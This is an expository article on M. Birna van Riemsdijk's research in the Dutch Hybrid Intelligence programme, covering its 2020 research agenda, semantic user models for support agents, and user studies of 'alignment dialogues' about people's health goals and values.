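# Birna van Riemsdijk's work in the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence programme

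## The Hybrid Intelligence programme and its research agenda, 2019 to 2021

Hybrid Intelligence is a Dutch research programme on artificial intelligence (AI) that works with people instead of replacing them. It runs from 2019 to 2029 with about €20 million in public funding, and is led by Frank van Harmelen, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. The term hybrid intelligence (HI) means a combination of human and machine intelligence that extends people's abilities. M. Birna van Riemsdijk, associate professor of Intimate Computing at the University of Twente, is one of the programme's researchers and works on software that supports people in their daily lives. She co-wrote the programme's 2020 research agenda and later co-supervised a doctoral thesis that the programme funded.

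### The programme

The programme's funding comes from Gravitation, a government scheme that supports consortia of leading Dutch scientists for ten years at a time. The research council NWO selects the consortia for the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science. On 30 August 2019, the University of Groningen (2019) reported that six consortia had won more than €100 million in total, including €19.0 million for Hybrid Intelligence. Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* (2019) gives the same figure for Hybrid Intelligence. TU Delft and Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched* both give €20 million, which looks like rounding.

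Van Harmelen was the main applicant. His five co-applicants were Maarten de Rijke and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam, Catholijn Jonker of TU Delft, Rineke Verbrugge of Groningen and Piek Vossen of the VU. Van Riemsdijk was not an applicant. The six universities in the group also included Leiden and Utrecht.

According to the proposal, as quoted by Leiden University, the systems would "augment and amplify rather than replace human intelligence". Its two examples were virtual agents and robots that help children with concentration problems to study, and virtual agents that go through the literature with scientists, form hypotheses and help design experiments. Jonker compared the idea to a sheepdog, which makes a shepherd better at herding sheep. The dog is much faster than the shepherd, but the shepherd is still needed for other skills.

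About five years in, the programme had 50 faculty members and was about to hire its third cohort of doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, according to undated slides by van Harmelen (*Hybrid Intelligence*). The first cohort had 30 people (2020 to 2023), the second had 20 (2023 to 2026), and the third was to have 25 (2025 to 2028). The team also started an annual conference, Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI). In *Characterising HHAI as a Research Field*, Kramer, Oey and colleagues (2026) reviewed the conference's papers from 2022 to 2025 and found a mix of disciplines and methods, with computer science still predominant.

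### Van Riemsdijk's route into the programme

Van Riemsdijk's early research was on agent programming languages, which are used to write programs, called agents, in terms of beliefs about their surroundings, goals and plans for reaching those goals. According to her University of Twente profile, she received her PhD on the subject from Utrecht University in 2006. She then spent two years as a postdoc at LMU Munich and became assistant professor at TU Delft in 2008. Many early titles in the online bibliography *M. Birna van Riemsdijk* are on agent languages such as Dribble and 3APL and on the semantics of goals. From about 2013 the titles shift towards families, children, norms and daily activities. Her work on supportive technology that takes people's norms and values into account won her a Vidi, a personal research grant, and the Dutch Prize for Research in ICT in 2014.

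That later work centres on support agents, programs that help a person with daily activities or with changing a habit, for example by reminding or advising. Abstracts in TU Delft's *M.B. van Riemsdijk* mention virtual coaches and personal assistants, and explain that such programs need a model of their user because they cannot support someone well without information about that person's goals, values and context. Values here are what a person considers important in life, such as health, comfort or privacy, while norms are rules about what someone should or should not do. Technology that comes this close to a person's body, behaviour, relationships or private life is intimate technology, and van Riemsdijk calls building it with human vulnerability in mind intimate computing.

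In 2019, the year of the award, she moved from Delft, which belonged to the consortium, to Twente, which did not. The programme's research agenda, *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* by Akata, Balliet and colleagues, appeared in the August 2020 issue of the IEEE Computer Society's magazine *Computer*. Van Riemsdijk is one of its 26 authors, with TU Delft as her affiliation on the title page and Twente in the author notes at the back. Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, according to University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*, and van Riemsdijk is the contact person there. The university does not say whether her arrival had anything to do with its joining. Van Harmelen's slides mention seven universities without naming the seventh. It is probably Twente, though VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence* and Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre* still list the original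 six.

None of this amounts to a management role. The award notices of 2019 do not mention her. Her Twente profile lists no office in Hybrid Intelligence, though it does list board seats at the international foundation for research on multi-agent systems (2012 to 2018) and at the joint ICT research body of the four Dutch technical universities (2015 to 2021). The term "contact person" does not show how much organising she did.

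There is also no sign of a second joint agenda co-written by van Riemsdijk. The bibliography *M. Birna van Riemsdijk* runs to 2025 and lists no such title after 2020, but it is incomplete. It omits a 2025 article on human vulnerability that she co-wrote, which is listed in the University of Twente's *HMI Publications*. Two later group papers on HI appeared without her. *Viewpoint*, by Dudzik, van der Waa and colleagues, discusses HI for people with type 2 diabetes who are changing their lifestyle. *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams*, by Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2026), discusses the qualities of a good human–AI team. The titles van Riemsdijk published after 2020 are narrower, and many of them concern what a support agent should know about its user and the user's situation.

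### The agenda of 2020

The research agenda by Akata and colleagues won *Computer*'s best paper award for 2020 and has 347 citations in Scopus.

"A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence" defines hybrid intelligence (HI) as the combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people instead of replacing them, so as to make meaningful decisions, act appropriately and "achieve goals that were unreachable by either humans or machines alone". The first condition, that AI should augment people and not replace them, is a choice about what AI is for. The second, that the combination reaches goals neither could reach alone, is a factual claim about performance that can turn out false. If a hospital keeps a doctor alongside a diagnostic program that does just as well without one, the first condition holds and the second fails.

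Akata and colleagues wrote that AI in 2020 surpassed people in many tasks of pattern recognition, machine learning, reasoning and optimisation. It fell short on general world knowledge and common sense, and on four human capabilities: collaboration, adaptability, responsibility in terms of norms and values, and explanation. Those four became the programme's research lines, which are collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable HI, or CARE. The programme is therefore more or less organised around what AI did badly in 2020, which affects how well it has aged.

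Collaborative HI is about teams. Much of it depends on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe and want, including what they believe about oneself. Adaptive HI is about systems that keep learning after deployment. According to the research agenda, the more such a system changes in use, the harder it becomes to keep it safe and to explain what it did. Designers can put limits into the reward the system learns from, write them down as explicit rules or restrict what the system may try out. Two of the adaptive questions bear directly on support agents. One is how a system can follow a change in someone's preferences without relearning everything. The other is how designers can combine the flexibility of machine learning with the precision and readability of symbolic knowledge, meaning facts and rules that a person can inspect.

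The need was practical. Van Harmelen quotes Dalibor Vasilic, a plastic surgeon at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, on the robotic microscope the hospital had bought with great enthusiasm: "It doesn't adapt to me, I have to adapt to it".

Under responsible HI there are six questions, all about what the authors call ELS considerations: ethical, legal and societal ones. Three carry the label "ethics in design" and are questions for the people who build a system:

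- How can they include ELS considerations in the development process?
- How can they verify an agent's architecture and behaviour, so as to prove its ethical "scope"?
- How can they measure ELS performance, and compare systems that someone designed with systems that learned?

Two of the six questions are labelled "ethics by design" and are about systems with some ethical competence of their own. One is what worries come with systems that can reason about the ethical, legal and societal (ELS) consequences of their own decisions. The other is how to keep such systems aligned with ELS considerations through design, development and use. The last of the six has no label and is about the new computational techniques needed for mixed groups of people and agents.

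The verification question is probably the hardest. Proving that a system stays within its ethical scope requires a specification of ethical behaviour, which is already difficult to write. If the system also adapts during use, as the adaptive research line requires, the proof has to cover its future versions too.

For explainable HI, Akata and colleagues start from how people explain things to one another. Everyday explanations are contrastive (people ask why one thing happened rather than another), selective (people pick one or two causes from a long chain) and social (the explainer fits them to what the listener seems to believe already). Akata and colleagues derive five questions from this. How can humans and machines build shared representations, of the outside world and of the problem-solving itself, as a basis for explanation? Which types of explanation make decisions more transparent?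 How can a system communicate explanations so that they improve the user's trust and lead to successful collaboration? How can it fit them to the user's needs and capabilities? How can researchers evaluate the quality and strength of explanations?

The question about trust is misdirected, or at least incomplete, because more trust is good only when the system is trustworthy. An explanation that suits its listener well could raise confidence in a wrong answer. A better measure is whether explanations help users judge if a decision is accurate, as they did in studies mentioned in the same article.

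In the University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023), Bart Verheij describes an experiment from the programme, done with the doctoral student Cor Steging, on a rule of Dutch tort law that defines when someone owes compensation for damage. They wrote the rule out as a formal model, generated cases from it and trained a machine-learning model on the cases to see whether it would rediscover the rule. The trained model mostly gave the right answers but had not learned the rule's structure. An explanation of its decisions would have revealed this only if it was faithful to how the model reached them, rather than merely persuasive.

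### Ethical reasoning about systems and by systems

Akata and colleagues divide the responsible research line into reasoning *about* the system and ethical reasoning *by* the system. Suppose a support agent is about to remind someone to take their medication while guests are in the room. A designer who asked beforehand whether reminders could embarrass people, or a court that asked afterwards who was liable for a missed dose, would be reasoning about the system. The agent would be doing ethical reasoning itself if it weighed the person's health against their privacy to decide whether to speak now or wait.

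Most of the first kind concerns law and design. The paper reviews proposals for liability, from strict liability for manufacturers to compulsory certification, and distinguishes some concepts that people often confuse. For example, legal personhood does not require moral agency, and a machine can be autonomous without being conscious of itself. For design, the paper points to "design for values", a family of methods for finding out what everyone affected by a system considers important, where those values conflict, and what the system should therefore do. The weak step is turning an abstract value into a concrete requirement, and the paper calls for more research on it.

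The agenda calls ethical reasoning by systems "an even more controversial issue", which raises the questions of whether machines can comprehend ethics at all and whose ethics should go in. Designers had mostly tried to translate a known moral theory into code, to model moral agency in general or to design an architecture for an ethical agent. The agenda then describes, in three sentences, a different approach in which users express their norms and values to the system at runtime, while using it, and ethical decisions emerge from the interaction between the two. The reason given is that "in particular for personal and intimate technologies" the right way to support a person depends heavily on context.

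When users state their values at runtime, they decide how much privacy counts against health, a choice the designer would make beforehand with a built-in moral theory. Users may decide differently on a weekday than at a birthday party, and the designer has to give them a way to state their values and the agent a way to store and reason with them. Letting the user decide seems clearly right for a reminder to one adult living alone, but less clearly so when a second person has a stake. A parent and a child who share their locations through an app may each state their values clearly and want opposite things. The paper does not specify whose values should take priority, or what happens when a user's stated values conflict with the law, although its adaptive research line calls for limits of that kind.

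The idea also appears in an odd place. It is part of the review of existing work, and none of the six questions that follow is about how users should state their values. The closest is about a method for alignment during "design, development, and use", of which only "use" applies. Van Riemsdijk and her co-authors took up the idea later, in work on conversations through which user and agent try to reach alignment.

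The passage closely matches van Riemsdijk's earlier research. Her Twente profile lists a 2018 article on resolving conflicts between norms automatically on the basis of user values, another from that year on a location-sharing app that supports children's values, and a 2015 paper on "socially adaptive electronic partners". "Intimate technologies" is also her vocabulary, and by 2020 intimate computing was in her job title. But the agenda does not identify who wrote which part, and the passage has no reference that would point to anyone. Several of her co-authors on that earlier work also signed the agenda: Mark Neerincx (both 2018 articles), Jonker (the 2015 paper) and Koen Hindriks (another 2015 paper, on agents that comply with norms). It is safe to conclude only that the passage comes out of a line of work in which van Riemsdijk was central and worked with others.

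### The premise in 2026

The agenda says that AI systems tend to be "idiots savants", as good as human experts or better, but only within a very narrow range. This was a fair description in 2020. The agenda argues that human experts have to stay in the loop because users will overestimate that range and give a system tasks for which it is not competent, possibly with catastrophic results.

Van Harmelen makes the polemical case for the programme in his talks. His keynote *Hybrid Intelligence* (2020), like the later slides, begins with predictions of full automation, such as Geoffrey Hinton's that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years. However, predictions that miss their date are weak support for a long-term research programme, because they show only that the timing was wrong.

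AI systems are no longer so narrow. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) lists software engineering, scientific discovery and mathematics as fields in which they have taken on new tasks, and cites work on the growing length and complexity of the software tasks they finish unaided. People in the programme had already qualified their claims about AI's limits. Verheij said of the tort-law experiment that machines cannot do the job by themselves "for now". Around the programme's halfway point, van Harmelen said in VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?* that AI could not yet formulate new hypotheses or design new experiments, but that perhaps it would, and it now does both.

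This danger persists in a different form. Fourati and colleagues still find that AI systems give false information, misunderstand context and perform unevenly across domains. Everyone knows where a chess program's competence ends, but the weak spots of a system that answers nearly any question fluently are harder to see, so users may overestimate AI more easily than they did in 2020.

Keeping an expert in the loop is a weaker remedy than it was. It helps if the expert judges the case at hand better than the machine does. Once the machine is right more often than the expert, each correction by the expert may remove an error or add one, and which happens more often needs to be measured for each task.

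Fourati and colleagues distinguish three grounds for keeping people involved. They place HI near the first, citing the 2020 agenda.

| Ground for human participation | Example | Does it persist as AI improves? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical or complementarity: people can do something that the AI cannot | Tasting a food product whose recipe an AI proposed | No, unless useful differences happen to remain |
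| Normative or developmental: taking part has worth in itself | A physician authorises a treatment because the responsibility is the physician's | Yes, as long as people value taking part |
| Emergence: the goal takes shape only during the interaction | A buyer gives quality more weight after seeing that prices hardly differ | Yes |

By this test, part of the agenda does depend on AI being weaker than people. The question about what mixed groups gain from complementary skills does, and so does the second half of the definition of HI: as machines improve, there will be fewer goals that only the pair can reach. Most of the responsible and explainable questions do not. Who is liable for a decision, and how anyone can verify the behaviour of the system that made it, are questions about strong systems at least as much as weak ones. Explanations that suit a particular listener become harder to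 give as the distance between system and listener grows. (A question can of course outlive its premise and still get an answer from better AI. Theory of mind may be a case: any agent that works with people needs it, whichever of them is cleverer.)

The runtime passage holds up best. A support agent's task is to help someone live as that person wants to live, and skill at other things does not give the agent that information. The demanding half of the definition is also easy to meet here, because no machine can take up running for someone else.

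One objection to asking people about their values is that a sufficiently capable agent might infer them from behaviour more accurately than people could state them. The emergence ground offers one answer, which is that there is often nothing definite to infer yet. Someone who wants to "get healthier" may find out how much they value sleep only when the agent proposes a run at six in the morning. But the argument of Fourati and colleagues is theoretical, with no experiment to support it so far, and they restrict it to goals grounded in a person's own continuing evaluation, which builds some of the conclusion into the definition. A very good predictor might also foresee where the person would end up. The rest of the answer therefore has to come from the normative ground. Even if the agent guesses correctly what someone values, whether it may act on that guess unasked depends on how much say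 people want over technology this close to them.

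## Alignment dialogues: the idea and the first user study, 2022 to 2023

An agent that asks people about their values has to store the answers in a form it can reason with. Van Riemsdijk and her colleagues use a semantic user model, an explicit, readable record of a person's activities, goals and values, and how these relate. By 2022 they could calculate advice from such a model and had tried to fill one through conversation. They then proposed alignment dialogues to keep the model up to date. In these conversations, a user and an agent try to reach or maintain alignment.

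### Semantic user models

In *What should I do?* (2018), Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk scored how much an activity promotes or harms a value, and let the situation change the score. Their example is a man with back problems whose agent discourages him from carrying things he doesn't need. Taking an umbrella scores −1 on health, but rain adds 3, so on a rainy day it scores +2. The agent adds up the scores for all the values. A positive total means he should take the umbrella, a negative total means he should not, and zero means he may do as he likes. A rule for a particular situation, such as rain, overrides the general rule.

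Because the record lists each value separately, the agent can also work out which reason a change affects. Cycling serves both health and sustainability, and snow makes it less healthy but no less sustainable. However, health and sustainability have to fit on one numerical scale, an assumption that Tielman and colleagues call "not trivial". This version also left out how much each value matters to the person.

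Berka, Balata and colleagues (2022), in *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents*, tried to gather the information for a user model by having a conversational agent interview visually impaired people about how they travel. These travellers' habits and needs differ a lot. Some will cross a street only at traffic lights, and to find a crossing, someone with a white cane needs information that someone with a guide dog does not.

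Their model was a tree of activities. For example, taking the bus is one way of going to work, and getting a ticket is part of taking the bus. The agent asked about these ways and parts, the values each activity promotes or harms, and where the person needs assistance.

Seven people took part in the first round and eight in the second, all native Czech speakers. The first round was in Czech, and an experimenter typed in what participants said because speech recognition for Czech was too unreliable. Participants could name any value, and many had trouble understanding what "value" meant in the dialogue. Some answers reversed the relation between activity and value. For example, "presence of a friend" was given as a value that swimming promotes, when the person probably meant that company makes swimming better. Other answers named negative things, such as fear.

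For the second round, the researchers asked about "routes" instead of "concretizations", fixed the depth of the tree, added a tutorial and offered seven values: comfort, health, independence, safety, socialising, time management and wealth. Participants also rated the importance of each value from 1 to 10, and this time they spoke English to a speech recogniser. The mean score on a standard usability questionnaire rose from 38 to 60 out of 100, which is still only marginally acceptable. The simpler model probably helped, since the speech recogniser introduced errors of its own. But the rounds differed in too many ways, and had too few participants, to tell which change raised the score.

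Berka and colleagues call the misunderstandings in these conversations "misalignments", a different sense from the mismatch between support and needs that the later work is about. They sort these misalignments into four levels. At three levels, users misunderstood the structure of the model, the concepts in it or the way to answer. At the fourth, the system misunderstood what users said. Confusion about structure or concepts often led to confusion about how to answer, and eventually to wrong information in the model. For example, the recogniser turned "by foot" into "buy food". The agent read answers back for confirmation, but some users confirmed errors because they missed them or did not want to bother correcting the agent. A user model can therefore be wrong even when the user has approved all of it.

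According to the paper's statement of contributions, Van Riemsdijk gave input on the design and execution of the study and did some of the writing and positioning. Berka and Balata built the conversational agents, and Tielman built the user model. The funding came from CoreSAEP, another NWO project, not from Hybrid Intelligence.

### The proposal

Even a correct user model goes out of date. Pei-Yu Chen, then a doctoral student at TU Delft, proposed alignment dialogues as a remedy in a one-page conference paper, *AI Alignment Dialogues* (2022). Chen, Tielman, Dirk Heylen, Jonker and van Riemsdijk made the full argument in a longer paper of the same title (2023). Hybrid Intelligence funded the longer paper, which does not list each author's contributions.

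In the paper's example, a man called John told his agent his ideal exercise schedule at the start. He no longer likes it, but the agent still asks him to stick to it. When he tells the agent that he doesn't like the schedule, it asks whether he is no longer motivated to exercise. John says he is still motivated but wants more variety, and he asks for swimming and for suggestions in a more random order. The agent agrees.

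The agent's question about motivation is useful because two men may skip the same exercise sessions for different reasons. One who has given up on exercise needs a new goal, while one who is bored with his schedule needs a different activity, such as swimming.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three things that can be aligned or misaligned. Their 2023 conference paper on the same work, *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, also describes the role of each.

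| What should match | Example of a mismatch | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's support and what the user needs or wants | The agent urges John to follow a schedule he dislikes | Purpose of the dialogue |
| The agent's user model and the user's view of themselves | The record still contains the old schedule | Means to good support |
| The user's actual and desired behaviour | John skips exercise that he wants to do | Sign that a dialogue may be needed |

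They call the match between support and needs the broadest of these, encompassing the other two, but one of their own scenarios suggests otherwise. In it, the agent proposes that John cycle to work for his health, and John does cycle, but for the sake of the environment. The support is right even though the user model is wrong. Nobody would notice the error until it snowed, when an agent that reasoned as in the 2018 framework would find less reason for him to cycle, while John would have as much reason as before.

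Misalignment has three possible causes: the agent reasons badly, its user model was wrong from the start, or something has changed since. The change may be in the context (it rains), the user's internal state (John is tired or in a bad mood) or the behaviour the user desires, as with the schedule. The kind of change affects what the agent should do with the user's answer. If it rains, the agent should suggest something else that day, but if John wants variety, it should make a lasting change to its user model.

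A dialogue starts when the user raises a problem, or when the agent checks in or notices that the user has not done what they planned. They then have a "support conversation" about what to do now. They may reschedule or cancel the run, or the agent may try to persuade the user to go after all. The dialogue can end there, for instance because more persuasion would only annoy the user. If the agent needs more information, it moves on to a "user model conversation" about the reasons behind the behaviour, including the user's values, and then updates the record or drops the subject. John's dialogue barely reaches this second conversation, and the agent gets a new schedule to record without finding out why he wants variety.

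### Asking people or watching them

The best-known alternative is to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and the system learns to maximise it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it.

Chen and colleagues' main objection to relying on behavioural data for support agents is that such data show past and present behaviour, while people use a support agent to change how they behave. If John exercises less than he would like, an accurate model of his behaviour describes the habit he wants to break. They also argue that values are hard to infer from behaviour, citing work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on inferring the preferences of irrational agents. Someone who skips a run may care little about health, or may care a great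 deal but lack willpower.

Their second objection is that models learned from data are often opaque, so users cannot easily understand or correct them. The third, from Marijn Sax, is that health apps can use personalisation to steer people towards the provider's goals. A direct conversation at least engages users openly instead of bypassing their decisions.

The objection about past behaviour is the strongest, though John's case complicates it because his agent went wrong by relying on something he had said. Statements go out of date just as data do, and a run of skipped sessions might have revealed the problem before John complained. The argument about manipulation is weaker. Alignment dialogues can include persuasion, and a company that knows which values make someone feel guilty can manipulate them more easily than one that knows only their step count. Whether it does so depends more on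 its incentives than on how it got the information.

The user model is readable, so John can inspect what the agent has concluded about him. Conversation alone would not solve the problem of opacity. If a language model chatted with John but didn't show him its conclusions, he would be no better off than with inverse reinforcement learning. In the doctoral thesis *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, Chen (2026) notes that the project began before large language models were widely used, and that these models could now run such dialogues but are hard to steer and inspect.

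Learning from behavioural data also has advantages. It requires no effort from the user, and participants in the focus groups often asked, "Why doesn't the system just learn from my behaviours automatically?" People have often not thought explicitly about their values, and Chen acknowledges that direct questions can produce incomplete or hypothetical answers that do not reflect how people act. Asking about a real event, such as a run missed that afternoon, should make answers less hypothetical, but it does less to reduce the temptation to give flattering ones.

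Chen and colleagues suspect a trade-off between privacy, correctness and effort, because an agent that neither tracks people nor asks them anything is unlikely to support them correctly. They do not know whether users see it that way. Their conference paper describes dialogue as "complementary" to behavioural data, which seems the more defensible position, since data can show people's habits and lapses and questions can help explain them.

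### One user's needs, now and later

Chen and colleagues study alignment with one user's needs and personal values, and they say explicitly that they do not aim to settle what would be morally right for the user to do. Most writing on AI alignment is about the risk that powerful systems will act against human values in general, which raises the question of whose values count. Focusing on one user sets that question aside and makes the problem much more tractable, because the designer only has to find out what one person cares about. But an agent could be perfectly aligned with John in this sense and still help him do something foolish or unfair to his family. The 2020 agenda's idea that users state their values at runtime had the same gap.

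A person's wants and needs can also conflict. John may want to stay on the sofa tonight but need to go running to reach his goal. The paper defines a need as a means to a goal that the agent promotes, and misalignment as support that "does not match what the user needs or wants". This definition is ambiguous when the two conflict. If support has to match both, the agent is misaligned whatever it does, but if matching one is enough, it is aligned whether it nags John or leaves him alone.

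The paper calls this a moral challenge and does not try to resolve it. It examines how users would like to talk about such conflicts, on the expectation that the dialogue will help the agent find the most appropriate support. This respects John's say, but he answers while he is on the sofa, so an agent that always accepted his answer would side with what he wants now. He could instead decide in advance how hard the agent may push him. One focus group participant asked for something close to that, a choice between "a tough trainer" and "a very empathetic trainer".

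### The focus groups

Both 2023 papers report the same two focus groups, which Chen and colleagues presented at the HHAI conference as an exploratory study. Thirteen adults took part, seven in one group and six in the other. The eight men and five women came from various countries and had a mean age of 26. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and social media. Each online session lasted about an hour and a half.

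Participants read six scenarios about John and imagined themselves in his place. In four of them, he departs from his plans because of bad weather, his mood, a birthday party or a change in the activities he wants to do. The others were the cycling scenario and one in which a pushy agent keeps asking him to exercise after he has refused. Each scenario came with one or two written dialogues. In some, the agent asks only surface questions, while in others it tries to uncover John's values. For instance, after John says that it is raining, the agent keeps asking until it learns that he values comfort. The dialogues also varied in who started them and when, and in whether the agent accepted a lapse or suggested an alternative.

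The researchers transcribed the discussions and used thematic analysis, labelling passages by topic, grouping the labels into themes and looking for connections between them. An independent researcher also labelled passages, and together they discussed disagreements until they agreed.

Most participants disliked the dialogues that went into more depth, finding them annoying or irrelevant even when they understood the purpose. The agent came across as passive-aggressive or sarcastic when it acknowledged John's values, and its question about whether a lapse was a one-time thing seemed weird. Participants preferred the agent to suggest an alternative rather than simply accept the lapse, and to start the conversation, as long as the user could give input.

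Some of the participants' negative feelings were about the agent, which they called rude or confusing, and some were about themselves. One said that a dialogue "just gives me guilt", and paraphrased it as "oh is health more important than your comfort?" Another objected to the term "cheat meal" because it implies wrongdoing. Preferences also differed, with one person wanting the agent to ask about exercise every time, even on tired days, and another wanting it to move the session without asking. The longer paper therefore recommends empathy, alternatives, factual explanations, careful wording, knowing when to stop and a style that suits the user.

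Participants least liked telling the agent their values directly, which is a problem for the proposal because this was the main advantage of dialogue over data. Chen and colleagues suggest that values may be too abstract, the conversation unfamiliar, the questions too personal too soon, or the timing wrong. People may also hear a request for reasons as a demand for justification, particularly from an agent that talks and so seems to have opinions about them.

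The study does not show which of these explanations is right. Participants read finished dialogues about John's values rather than answering the agent about their own. Being asked about one's own comfort might feel more intrusive than reading about his, or less intrusive if the agent understood the answer. Two group discussions among people in their twenties are also weak evidence of how common a reaction is, because participants influence one another.

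The two versions of a dialogue also often differed in several respects at once, including depth, timing and the solution offered. Some of the lines were clumsy. One participant could not see why both dialogues in a scenario ended by asking whether convenience was also important and should go into the system. Participants may therefore have disliked these particular sentences rather than questions about values in general. The focus groups do show that such questions can make people feel judged, which is enough reason to test the wording before building an agent around it. Chen and colleagues concluded that the next studies should let people experience the dialogues as they unfold, and later experiments did this.

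## Testing alignment dialogues, 2024 to 2026

The focus groups became the second chapter of Pei-Yu Chen's doctoral thesis, which Hybrid Intelligence funded and Chen defended at TU Delft on 9 March 2026. Catholijn Jonker and Dirk Heylen were the promotors, the professors formally responsible for the thesis, and Myrthe Tielman and van Riemsdijk were the copromotors. The later chapters cover an experiment on how an agent should ask people about a lapse, a group interview with health experts, an experiment on presenting the answers to someone else, and a prototype.

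Van Riemsdijk co-wrote the interview paper, the article on the questioning experiment, and the presentation study, which was still under review when the thesis appeared. She is the second author of the questioning article, *Why don't you do what you said you would?* by Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025), which is missing from the thesis's list of publications. The prototype has eight authors, and she is not one of them. Chen does not specify in the thesis who did what in the joint studies, but in the acknowledgements thanks van Riemsdijk for teaching "the nuances of research ethics" and for the freedom to explore ideas independently.

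### Three ways of asking why

The focus groups had only read finished dialogues about a fictional man. For the next study, the researchers recruited 234 people through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, and each talked to a chatbot about their own goals. They named one health goal and three situations in which they might fail to keep to it. The chatbot, which followed a fixed script, then discussed one of the three situations, picked at random, in one of three ways:

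- Why-questions: four open questions about which factors influenced the choice, why that is important, what feeling it gives, and why. They are modelled on laddering, an interview technique that works from the features of a situation through their consequences to the person's values.
- Focused questions: three open questions, about the social side of the situation, its context and the person's values, each with a definition.
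- Multiple choice: the same three topics, with lists of options. The list of values had nine entries, such as security and self-respect.

At the end, the chatbot put the answers into a recap, and participants rated how accurately and completely it captured their reasons. They also rated the conversation and how much shame, guilt and pride they felt. The questionnaire separated authentic pride, which goes with accomplishment, from hubristic pride, which is closer to arrogance. Chen gives these averages:

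| Measure (scale) | Why-questions | Focused questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame (1–5) | 2.66 | 2.45 | 2.42 |
| Guilt (1–5) | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| Authentic pride (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Hubristic pride (1–5) | 2.36 | 2.48 | 2.60 |
| Dialogue experience (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Accuracy of recap (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Completeness of recap (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |

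Three differences were statistically significant. Compared with focused questions, why-questions were associated with less authentic pride and a worse experience of the conversation, and multiple choice was associated with less complete recaps. The chapter's conclusion contradicts these results by attributing the lower completeness to the open why-questions. Shame and guilt did not differ significantly between the three groups. A person's general proneness to shame predicted both.

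Chen describes this as a tension between depth and ease. Multiple-choice questions take little effort but limit people to the listed reasons. Why-questions allow any reason, but they are tiring and can sound like a demand for justification. But the focused questions did about as well as the better of the other two on both measures, so a designer may not have to give up much depth or ease. The differences are also small, at about a quarter of a point out of seven for experience and 0.4 out of five for completeness.

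Ratings of focused questions and why-questions differed by education. Participants with a degree rated the experience 4.42 with focused questions and 4.02 with why-questions. Those who had only finished high school rated it 4.25 with focused questions and 4.43 with why-questions, although the last figure comes from only 17 people. People who have written essays probably find a question about "contextual aspects" easier to answer. Chen suggests a mixed format, with options to choose from and room for free text. This seems sensible, but none of the studies tested it.

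The similar levels of guilt do not show whether such questions make people feel judged, a worry raised in the focus groups. The researchers measured emotions only after the conversation, and everyone had just discussed a failure to keep to a goal, so it is unclear how much guilt any of the conversations caused. The high accuracy ratings for the recap show that the chatbot correctly repeated what participants had typed or selected, but not that participants gave their real reasons.

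### Getting to values

The agent needs people's values for its user model, but these turned out to be hard to get. The researchers coded each free-text answer for whether it contained anything new and, if so, whether it was about other people, the context or a value. When the chatbot asked directly which values had played a role, 51% of the answers contained something new, and 30% of those, or about 15% of all answers, were about a value. The indirect question "Why is it important to you?" had a similar result, with 14%. These figures leave out values that people had already mentioned, but even so, most people did not name a value when asked about values.

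Multiple-choice questions always produce an answer, because participants have to select from the list, but the selection may mean little. One participant who had missed the gym because of illness chose "contact frequency", a social factor, as a reason. Open questions had a similar problem. In about 15% of the answers to why-questions, people explained why they had set the goal rather than why they might fail to keep to it.

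Much of what people said fitted none of the three topics. They mentioned preferences, obligations, beliefs, practical or emotional consequences, and lasting constraints such as a health condition. Chen proposes adding these to the user model and using them to lead into a conversation about values. For example, someone who talks about an obligation may go on to explain why it is important. Values made up 40% of what followed a remark about norms or obligations, and 43% of what followed one about other people. But only 6% of the new answers to the first question were about other people, so the 43% comes from a handful of answers. The approach is worth trying because focus group participants disliked being asked about their values directly, but there is little evidence for it.

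Only 27% of answers to the fourth why-question contained something new, compared with 83% for the first. An agent that keeps asking "why" therefore soon gets little new information, while still annoying the user.

### Passing the answers on

In the earlier studies, the answers were only for the agent's use. The next two studies added a third party, such as a doctor or lifestyle coach, who sees the user only occasionally and could learn from the agent what happened between appointments.

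In the first study, five experts discussed such an agent for people with type 2 diabetes in one group session. Four were senior scientists in personalised health, two of whom also worked part-time in healthcare, and the fifth researched machine learning for health data. They looked at a storyboard about a patient who wants to exercise three times a week. After five days without exercise, the agent asks him why, and he says his family was visiting. A few weeks later, it finds his grandson's birthday in his calendar and advises him to discuss the party food with his GP's assistant. The agent also tells the assistant how important family is to him.

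The experts saw a need for this. GPs typically see these patients three or four times a year for about 15 minutes, and they rarely discuss values because they lack time and training. The experts were most interested in the summary for care providers, as long as it suited the reader. A GP would want only what affects a medical decision, such as why a patient is not following advice. The experts were sceptical about an agent that suggests treatments, and they worried about privacy and about scripts too rigid for the way such conversations develop.

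The thesis's abstract draws on this session when it describes such agents as facilitating early diagnoses and sensitive discussions. That claim is too strong, because the session only showed what five people expected of a system that existed only as a storyboard, and no patients took part. Patients could well see the privacy problem differently from experts. The problem also affects the quality of the information. A man who skips exercise because he has been drinking might tell an app, but perhaps not if he knows his GP will read a summary.

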